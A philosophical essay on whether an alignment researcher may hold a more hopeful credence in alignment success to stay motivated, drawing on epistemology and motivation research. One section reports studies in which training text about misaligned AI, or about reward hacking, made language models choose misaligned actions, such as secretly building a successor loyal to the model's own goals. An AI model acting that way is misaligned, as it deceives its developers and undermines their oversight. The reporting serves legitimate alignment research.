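David Velleman discussed choices of this kind in "Epistemic Freedom" (1989). He thinks an intention is a belief that you will do something, where having the belief leads you to do it. Holton explains in *Free Will XV*, his lecture notes on the paper, that this can let you correctly affirm any of several incompatible propositions, because whichever one you affirm will turn out to be true. For example, if you are wondering whether to have soup or a sandwich for lunch, you can say either without evidence, because you will have whichever you say.

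This is a freedom in what you may believe, and you can have it even if the future is already determined. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* lists Velleman among the philosophers trying to explain why we *feel* free or why the future seems open when we deliberate.

The researchers seem to have a similar freedom. An evidentialist can't object that a credence of 0.55 would conflict with their evidence, because it wouldn't once they all held it. The researchers also have an excellent practical reason to prefer 0.55, since the chance of SUCCESS would be much higher. If the benefits of a belief ever help to determine what to believe, this seems to be the case where they are most likely to do so. We would use the benefits only to choose between credences that the evidence allows, so we wouldn't have to weigh benefits against evidence.

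But the researchers have to adopt the hopeful credence before they have sufficient evidence for it, because part of that evidence is that they have adopted it. They expect to have the evidence as soon as they adopt the credence. One could say that this is good enough, because they never hold a credence that their evidence fails to support. Someone stricter will say that evidence can justify a belief only if it is available to base the belief on.

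Researchers whose credence equals the chance of SUCCESS should expect a Brier penalty of that chance multiplied by the chance of failure. This is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 at the gloomy credence and 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475 at the hopeful one. Researchers who only wanted accurate credences would therefore choose to be gloomy, even though this makes alignment less likely, because a likely failure is easier to forecast than a nearly even contest. It would be absurd to take the lower penalty as evidence that alignment will fail. Trying to end up with an accurate belief is evidently different from trying to find out what is true, and considerations that help with the first may have no bearing on the second.

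This suggests that the researchers are better described as deciding whether to work. If they agreed to work and could rely on each other, they would have evidence that *w* will be 0.9, and could infer that the chance of SUCCESS is 0.55. An evidentialist can accept this, because their practical reasons would then be reasons for action, and their credence would follow from an ordinary prediction about what they will do.

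The researchers may not be able to rely on each other, or on themselves. If only a fifth of them have worked for the last ten years, an outsider would predict that only a fifth will work next year. It isn't obvious that the researchers can ignore their record when they decide to do better.

### Believing that you will persist

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) argues that people can sometimes believe they will succeed where their evidence suggests they will fail, a view Marušić developed in his 2015 book, *Evidence and Agency*. In one of his examples, you decide to give up smoking and throw away your cigarettes. But you have read that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they give up for good, and you have no reason to think you are different. Should you believe that you won't smoke again?

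Believing that you will quit smoking goes against your evidence, but Marušić says your decision to quit isn't serious unless you believe it. Without that belief, you can't sincerely tell your family that you won't smoke any more, and it's hard to see why you would move your dinner reservation to the non-smoking section.

Marušić argues that you should believe you will quit smoking if your decision to quit is rational. You can settle what you will do by predicting it from the evidence, as your doctor might, or by deciding it based on your reasons for doing it. He thinks you should decide whenever the matter is up to you, which he takes to mean that you could fail only by ceasing to try. Quitting smoking meets this condition, but getting into Yale Law School doesn't, because you could do your best and still lose out to better candidates.

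On this view, Marušić notes, it is typically rational to believe you will do something because *doing it* is worthwhile, and only in unusual cases because believing it is. Ziska separates the belief from the benefits of holding it more sharply. He argues that when we form an intention, we typically also form a belief about what we will do, and that this belief doesn't rest on evidence but doesn't have to rest on those benefits either. A philosopher can therefore reject evidentialism here without becoming a pragmatist.

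Judging by her record, Ana will probably leave the field, but whether she stays seems to be up to her. She could lose her job, but Marušić lets us set aside such possibilities, just as someone getting married sets aside the possibility that their partner will leave. On his view, if her work is worth doing, she can decide to stay and believe that she will.

SUCCESS is not up to her, because she could work until she retires and still see the field fail. Nor is it up to all the researchers together. If they all worked, the chance of SUCCESS in our example would be 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.60, so they would still fail four times in ten. Together they can decide the value of *w*, but the other two numbers depend on how hard the problem is. POSSIBLE is even further from anyone's control. Marušić says his view doesn't support believing in God for practical reasons, because it isn't up to us whether God exists.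 The same is true of whether an alignment method exists.

So even if Marušić is right, Ana gains very little confidence in SUCCESS. Suppose her credence that she will stay rises from 0.4 to 1. Since her work adds 0.00002 to the chance of SUCCESS, her credence in SUCCESS should rise by 0.6 × 0.00002, from 0.20 to 0.200012. She can decide to work on the problem, but she has to judge from evidence how likely it is that anyone will solve it.

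Velleman would probably not allow Ana to believe as much as Marušić would. Velleman is discussing beliefs that make themselves true, as when you decide to have an espresso and so have one. Marušić points out that the espresso machine may break down. He says that beliefs about our own actions only *aim* at making themselves true, or at least at coming true, and can fail. His account can therefore include difficult actions, but it also means that Ana's belief that she will stay may well be false.

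The most serious objection is that she also seems to know that she will probably leave. If she draws this conclusion from her record, she will believe both that she will stay and that she probably won't. Marušić replies that she shouldn't draw it, and accepts that people must sometimes give up self-knowledge to act. In his example, Christ tells Saint Peter that Peter will deny him, and Peter insists that he won't. Marušić thinks Peter was right to keep his intention and not to believe the prediction. He admits that this reply is uncomfortable and that some readers will think it refutes his view.

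I think the drawback is more serious than he allows, because people often need to know that they are likely to fail. If Ana expects that she may leave, she can train a colleague to take over her experiments, or arrange to work with someone who will notice when she starts to drift. Marušić could reply that she only has to recognise that staying is *difficult*. But he defines a difficult action, for these purposes, as one the agent is likely to fail to do, so she can hardly plan around the difficulty without thinking about how likely she is to leave.

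### Can writing about AI make it misaligned?

In the cases so far, belief affects SUCCESS through people's work. What people *write* might also affect it, because developers train AI systems on text from the internet. In a lot of this text, people predict that powerful AI will deceive people or seek power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that these predictions may become self-fulfilling. A model could learn from them that advanced AI systems tend to be misaligned, and then behave that way itself. The paper cites an experiment in which training on documents about reward hacking, meaning getting a high score without doing the task as intended, led to reward hacking.

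In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by training language models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. The models differed in the text about AI they were trained on. One trained on ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed most discussion of AI from the text using a list of blocked terms. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, research papers and stories. In one model's synthetic documents, AI systems behaved badly when the stakes were high, and in the other's they behaved well.

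The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, the model is asked to design its own successor, and can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The synthetic documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions but not the other 1,503, which the researchers used to test whether any effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

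| What the model read about AI | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

These results are good evidence that descriptions of AI can change a small model's answers about what an AI assistant would do, but weaker evidence that pessimistic writing is harmful. The documents about misaligned AI raised the rate by only six percentage points on the matching questions and had no effect on the others. Removing discussion of AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral as well as pessimistic material, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the pessimistic material.

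The effects also changed when the researchers trained the models further to be helpful and safe. After this training, when prompted to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on documents about aligned AI. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away later. The harm did last when they added such documents only near the end of the original training.

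The researchers acknowledge several limits in their paper. The questions are simple choices between two actions, and a model that picks the right answer might still behave badly in a long task. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers had the resources for only one training run for each condition. They also left out several methods that leading companies use in later training, so nobody knows whether the effects would survive in a commercial system.

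For Ana, it matters that these experiments varied what the models read about how AI systems behave. The researchers didn't test whether a model improves after reading forecasts that people will solve alignment. Many of the helpful documents described an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, so writers can discuss danger and still have a good effect.

This route depends on what people publish, not on what they believe. Even a pessimist could improve the models by publishing stories about trustworthy AI. If the technique works in larger models, that is evidence for TRACTABLE and should make Ana's colleagues a little more hopeful, whether or not hope helps them work. But it gives her a reason to write certain documents, not to believe SUCCESS. If she worries that her gloomy forecasts will end up in the training data, she can leave them at 0.20 and ask developers to filter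 them out, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* suggests for writing about "AI doom".

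## Ways to keep working that do not need the belief

The hard case assumes that only a belief in SUCCESS will keep Ana at work. But her only evidence for this is several months of watching herself, and she may be wrong. If something else would keep her working, she doesn't need to change her forecast.

### Does expecting success make people work harder?

Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, compared two ways of being positive about the future. People with a positive *expectation* judge that what they want is likely to happen, while people with a positive *fantasy* enjoy imagining it, however likely it is. The researchers asked four groups about both: graduating students in Munich who needed jobs, American students with a crush on someone they weren't dating, students on a psychology course, and patients about to have a hip replaced. They checked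 how people had got on weeks or months later (two years, in one study).

The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. Each one controls for the other way of thinking.

| Group | People followed up | Expectation and success | Expectation and effort | Fantasy and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job seekers | 40 | 0.41 (job offers) | −0.04 (applications sent) | −0.40 |
| Students with a crush | 83 | 0.55 (starting a relationship) | 0.11 (confessing the crush) | −0.21 |
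| Psychology students | 117 | 0.21 (improvement in grade) | 0.20 (study effort) | −0.25 |
| Hip patients | 51 | 0.27 to 0.37 (measures of recovery) | not measured | not measured |

People who expected to succeed did better in all four groups. But expectation predicted effort only among the psychology students, where a correlation of 0.20 accounts for about 4% of the variation in how hard they studied. The confident job seekers sent out no more applications than the others. Oettingen and Mayer suggest that they may already have had good records and thought a few applications would be enough. If so, their confidence predicted their success without causing it.

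Positive fantasies predicted less effort in every group where the researchers measured effort. In a later summary, Oettingen and Reininger (2016) say that such fantasies reduce effort at least when the goal is hard to reach, as it is in alignment. Picturing the celebrations might cheer Ana up for an afternoon, but these results give her no reason to think it would help her work.

Other psychologists have studied self-efficacy, a person's confidence that she can do a particular task. Confident students tend to do better. *Linking academic buoyancy and math achievement in secondary school students* cites a correlation of 0.31 between academic self-efficacy and achievement. But able students have good reason to be confident, so the correlation doesn't show whether confidence helps. Ana is asking whether the same person does better after becoming more confident.

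Sitzmann and Yeo (2013), in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*, pooled studies that followed the same people over time. Self-efficacy correlated with performance at 0.23, but when they controlled for steady trends, the correlation fell to 0.06 and was no longer statistically significant. People who practise a task usually become both better at it and more confident, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. The correlation between past performance and self-efficacy fell only from 0.40 to 0.30. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* (2006) reports the same pattern for classroom exams and a computerised learning task, where doing well raised later confidence but confidence didn't raise later performance.

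Confidence may still affect performance. Longitudinal studies of students suggest that in adults each influences the other, though performance has the stronger effect. In *Discrepancy between performance and feedback affects mathematics student teachers’ self-efficacy*, trainee teachers whose feedback was better than their performance reported more confidence and motivation before their next test. Of these results, this is probably the closest to what Ana has noticed about herself. However, the trainees only reported how motivated they felt, and the finding doesn't show that they worked harder.

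None of these people were alignment researchers, and most were thinking about outcomes that depended largely on their own efforts and that they would learn fairly soon. SUCCESS depends on thousands of other people and may take decades. A job seeker who expects an offer has some reason to think his applications will lead to one, whereas Ana could be sure that the field will succeed and have no idea whether her own work will matter. Oettingen and Mayer also think that expectations are a sound basis for effort because expectations draw on past experience. If Ana acquired a belief in SUCCESS for her morale, it would not draw on past experience, so their results are weak evidence about what it would do for her.

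Ana may still be an exception, and she could find out more easily than by changing her beliefs. Every Monday for six months, she could write down how hopeful she is and how last week's experiments went, then add up her hours at the end of the week. If she works longer after good results whether or not she feels hopeful, her motivation probably comes from the results. She could then plan her work to produce results more often, for example by splitting a two-year project into two-week experiments.

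### Forecast, feeling and effort

*Fighting without hope*, a forum post by Akash, is about people who think their projects will probably fail and find it hard to stay motivated. Akash distinguishes *epistemic hope* (thinking a plan is likely to work) from *emotional hope* (feeling good about it), and both from effort. Alice thinks her plan is 80% likely to work, feels good about it and works hard. Bob gives his plan less than a 10% chance, but he works hard too and is proud of himself and his colleagues for attempting something so difficult. Carol gives hers the same low chance and feels frustrated and hopeless, but she also works hard, perhaps out of habit or because she has something to protect.

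Ana has always described her trouble as a matter of epistemic hope. But in her good months her estimate is higher and her mood is better, so she can't easily tell which keeps her working. If it is the mood, she could become more like Bob without changing her forecast. Akash recommends spending time with people one admires and recalling specific pieces of work that seem dignified whatever their chances of success.

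The post describes people Akash knows and includes no measurements, so it shows at most that some people work hard despite grim forecasts. That refutes the claim that nobody can, but it doesn't show that Ana can. One commenter, who works in healthcare in rural Uganda, reported having fewer such difficulties because of the joys of front-line work, but alignment researchers rarely see anyone benefit from what they do.

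### What Ana's work is worth at a credence of 0.20

Ana could also ask whether her work is worth doing if her forecast is right. In the earlier example, one more researcher raised the chance of SUCCESS by 0.00002. Suppose that failure would kill one person in a hundred, or about 80 million people, which is far less than many people in the field fear. Ana's staying in the field then saves, on average,

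0.00002 × 80,000,000 = 1,600 lives.

If her best alternative career would save 200, she should stay. She would still have reason to stay if she had overestimated her effect on SUCCESS by a factor of seven, but not by a factor of nine.

This calculation depends on the difference her work makes to the chance of SUCCESS, not on her credence of 0.20. An increase of 0.00002 is worth the same whether the chance starts at 0.20 or 0.05. Her credence can still matter indirectly. If it fell because she had come to think that alignment research achieves nothing, she would also expect her own work to make less difference. If it fell because companies were moving faster than she had thought, each researcher might make less difference or more, and she would have to work out which.

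The calculation also assumes that her work does no harm, a qualification Akash makes too. If her methods were as likely to help companies build dangerous systems sooner as to make those systems safe, the two effects could cancel out and she would save nobody.

A probability of one in 50,000 is large enough to act on. People sensibly fasten their seat belts for journeys that are much safer than that. Some people distrust expected values when the probabilities are very small, and they are right to if the probability is one in a trillion and somebody made it up. The main weakness of this calculation is that the one in 50,000 comes from a guess about what doubling the field would do, and nobody knows how good that guess is.

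Ana might accept all this and still go home early. On these figures, her career has only a one in 50,000 chance of deciding whether people succeed, and even if it did, she would probably never find out. The most likely outcome is that she works for decades and the field fails. Our feelings also don't grow in proportion to the numbers involved, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. If Ana learned that her work would save 16,000 people instead of 1,600, she would hardly feel ten times as eager to do it. Akash suggests reminding oneself of scope insensitivity when a small probability feels like nothing. The reminder can correct Ana's judgement about whether to stay, but it may not give her much more energy to work.

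So the calculation removes one argument for raising Ana's credence, because she doesn't have to believe SUCCESS to have a good reason to work. If she still needs help staying motivated, that help only has to get her to do what she already has reason to do, without making the work look more promising than it is.

### Planning as if alignment is tractable

One candidate is acceptance, which means treating a proposition as a premise for planning and action, whether or not you believe it. People can accept a proposition, as they can suppose one, because doing so is useful. Ana could plan each workday on the premise that more work will help, and still leave that question open at home. Unlike Soares, who was certain inside his compartments, she would never have to be certain of anything.

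Accepting TRACTABLE as a premise does no harm when she is choosing between alignment projects. Suppose her credence in TRACTABLE is 0.4, and two projects are worth 10 and 6 if TRACTABLE is true and nothing if it is false. Based on her credence, their expected values are 4 and 2.4. If she accepts TRACTABLE, she treats them as worth 10 and 6. She chooses the first project either way, because her work in the laboratory matters only if TRACTABLE is true.

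A third option is to campaign for rules that would delay superhuman systems, which is worth 5 whether or not alignment is tractable. On her credence, she should campaign, because alignment work is worth only 4. If she keeps planning on the premise, she will stay in the laboratory, because she will value alignment work at 10. She will therefore go wrong by relying on the premise when she compares alignment work with something that would be useful even if alignment work weren't. She would make the same mistake when advising a funder who could pay for either.

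She also has to pick the right premise. If she planned on SUCCESS, or on present techniques extending to more capable systems, she would make the same mistakes as if she believed it. But she can drop a premise, unlike a belief, when she talks to a funder.

Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, doubt that acceptance can justify persevering with a difficult goal. They say that the classic defences of acceptance, by Michael Bratman and Jonathan Cohen, depend on what is at stake. You might believe that a two-storey ladder is sound and still plan as though it weren't, because a fall would be so bad. A novelist who plans on becoming famous, while believing that she almost certainly won't, is instead like someone who climbs a ladder she thinks is broken, and she may lose years of her life to the attempt.

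They allow one exception, taken from Jacob Ross: it can make sense to act on an unlikely hypothesis if being right about it matters even more than being wrong. They think this only helps people who value their chosen goal far more than any alternative, and most of us have several good options. But if Ana's work would save 1,600 lives and her next best career 200, she is one of those people. She also assumes only that work helps, not that she will succeed, and work could help even if the field fails.

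Morton and Paul also object that acceptance gives a person "two sets of books", with two answers to whether she will succeed. This objection seems fair if Ana accepts SUCCESS while thinking it unlikely. It is weaker against accepting TRACTABLE for the purpose of choosing experiments, since she would choose the same experiments under either set of books.

### Hoping for success and believing in a project

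On a common definition, hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible but not certain. Ana wants SUCCESS and gives it a credence of 0.20, so by this definition she already hopes for it. Evidence could make her hope unreasonable only by showing that SUCCESS was impossible or nearly so.

But by this definition she hopes just as much in the months when she drifts, because she still wants SUCCESS and her credence is still 0.20. So she must lack something else in those months, presumably a readiness to keep the possibility in mind and to act with it in view. She can do something about that, because she partly controls what she pays attention to, and the fact that attending to the possibility helps her work is an ordinary reason to attend to it.

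The research on fantasies suggests some caution about how Ana thinks about the possibility of success. Oettingen and Mayer asked their hip patients to imagine scenes from their recovery. One pictured keeping up easily with friends on a walk. Another imagined going to buy a newspaper and wondered how to open the door while using a cane. Patients whose scenes felt less rosy tended to recover better, even when the researchers controlled for how well they expected to do. The study can't show that the worries helped. But if Ana wants to dwell on success, it seems safer to think about the next obstacle than about the day the problem is solved.

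Morton and Paul think that hope is easiest to justify when someone has no good alternative. Their examples are what Adrienne Martin (*How We Hope*, 2013) calls trials, such as serious illness or an unjust prison sentence. Someone who could do something else may waste years by hoping against strong evidence. Ana could do something else, so her hope can't justify her staying. But if the difference her work makes already justifies it, her hope only has to make staying easier.

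People who discuss rationality and AI risk online have proposed another attitude, *believing in* a project. One of them asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but they wrote things like "kindness" and "the environment". She first thought they were confused, but later decided that they were giving useful information about where they were willing to invest their effort. On her account, predicting that a bakery will survive its first year is something like making a bet, while believing in the bakery is more like backing it with your own money, because your support helps determine what happens.

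A target can differ considerably from a prediction. She might aim to finish a difficult email in three hours, because the target helps her decide how long to spend on each sentence, and still predict that it will take longer. She says she learned to keep the two separate partly by playing hard games for about twenty hours, trying her best to win while knowing she would probably lose. This is only one person's report, but Ana needs the same skill and could practise it on something less important than her career.

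Ana could believe in alignment research in this sense at a credence of 0.20, putting her effort behind it because she thought the effort well spent. But "I believe in this" often sounds like a forecast, and some people who replied to the proposal said they use the phrase that way. A student who hears it from Ana may think she is predicting success. Under the proposal's test for this kind of deception, a statement passes if it would still have its intended effect on listeners who could see why the speaker made it. "I'm giving the next five years to this" passes, but "We're going to solve it" fails when the speaker says it to keep up morale.

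### Should Ana revise her expectations more slowly?

All of these methods let Ana keep her credence in line with the evidence. Morton and Paul give a reason to think that her expectations themselves might properly resist bad news. They discuss grit, the capacity to persevere with a long and difficult goal. People often give up because setbacks convince them that they will fail, rather than because they have stopped caring. A rational person who updated on every setback would switch as soon as another good option looked more promising, and so would rarely finish anything difficult.

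They don't think commitment requires believing that you will succeed. A student may turn down a well-paid job and move across the country for a PhD while quite unsure that she will finish, and nobody would doubt that she is serious. In their view, she only has to believe success is possible. They disagree here with Marušić, pointing out that his view covers only what is up to us, and that someone starting a long project usually can't yet know whether finishing it is up to her.

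Their own proposal distinguishes the reasons for a belief from the standards by which we judge those reasons. They assume, as Shah does, that practical considerations can't be premises in reasoning about what to believe. But we also need some policy about how much evidence it takes to change our minds. They argue that the evidence often permits more than one such policy, and that we may then have whichever one best serves our goals. Someone committed to a long project therefore does well to require more evidence than a bystander would before revising her expectations.

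For example, a student who is still choosing a subject might sensibly rule out English after one disastrous essay. Once she has chosen physics, she should need much more than one bad exam to conclude that she isn't good enough. She still uses the exam to change how she studies, and she keeps count of bad results, so that if they continue she will at some point lower her expectations sharply. She also can't use the higher threshold to reinterpret old evidence. An adult who has repeatedly failed to run a mile in under ten minutes, for instance, can't make it reasonable to expect a career as a world-class runner by resolving to have one.

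Morton and Paul also think that the best policy depends on a person's circumstances. A student from a poor family who stays in a course and fails it may lose his funding, so he may be better off noticing early signs of trouble. The same might be true of Ana if she lives on one-year grants and has no savings.

An evidentialist can ask Morton and Paul how their account handles credences. Suppose an experiment fails, and Ana agrees that this result was twice as likely if SUCCESS is false as if it is true. Her odds on SUCCESS were 1 to 4, so they should now be 1 to 8, a credence of about 0.11. If she stays at 0.20 because she is committed to the field, she contradicts her own view of what the experiment showed. Morton and Paul could reply that evidence seldom comes with a number like "twice as likely", and that a committed researcher may reasonably read the failure as less telling. That gives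 her some latitude, but an evidentialist who thinks that each body of evidence supports only one attitude will reject even that. Morton and Paul prefer to state their account in terms of outright belief, and they don't work out the details for credences.

Another difficulty is that Ana can compare herself with the person she was before she committed. *No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that the account leaves unclear how a person's deliberation before taking on a goal fits with her deliberation afterwards. If Ana remembers that the same failure would once have taken her to 0.11, and all that has changed is that she has joined the field, it is hard to see why she should trust the 0.20. Morton and Paul say that these policies normally work in the background and that we seldom choose them. That may be true of most people, but Ana has been thinking about hers almost constantly.

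Even if they are right, their account gives her less than she wanted. It could slow the fall in her credence from 0.20, but it couldn't take her from there to believing in SUCCESS, because they say no permissible policy allows delusive optimism. Following it also makes people slower to respond to good news.

Ana may not need a higher threshold for SUCCESS. Morton and Paul's examples are mostly personal goals. If a student's chance of finishing her PhD falls from 0.60 to 0.20, the expected value of trying falls by two thirds, so she has a lot to lose by becoming discouraged too early. The value of Ana's work depends on how much it raises the chance of SUCCESS, and she can become less confident of SUCCESS without lowering her estimate of that effect. A higher threshold would be more useful to her for a smaller question, such as whether her current line of research is any good, because one failed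 experiment rarely settles that.

Ana could also keep her credence up to date and be slow to reconsider only her *plans*. Bratman holds that intentions normally resist reconsideration. Morton and Paul object that someone who refused to reconsider would miss good reasons to quit, but Bratman recommends thinking again from time to time when the stakes are high and one can do so calmly and without much effort. Ana could decide to review her future in the field every June and December. If an experiment in March lowers her credence from 0.20 to 0.11, she writes down the new figure and tells anyone who asks. She then goes on with the next experiment and waits until June to ask whether her work still makes enough of a difference for her to stay.
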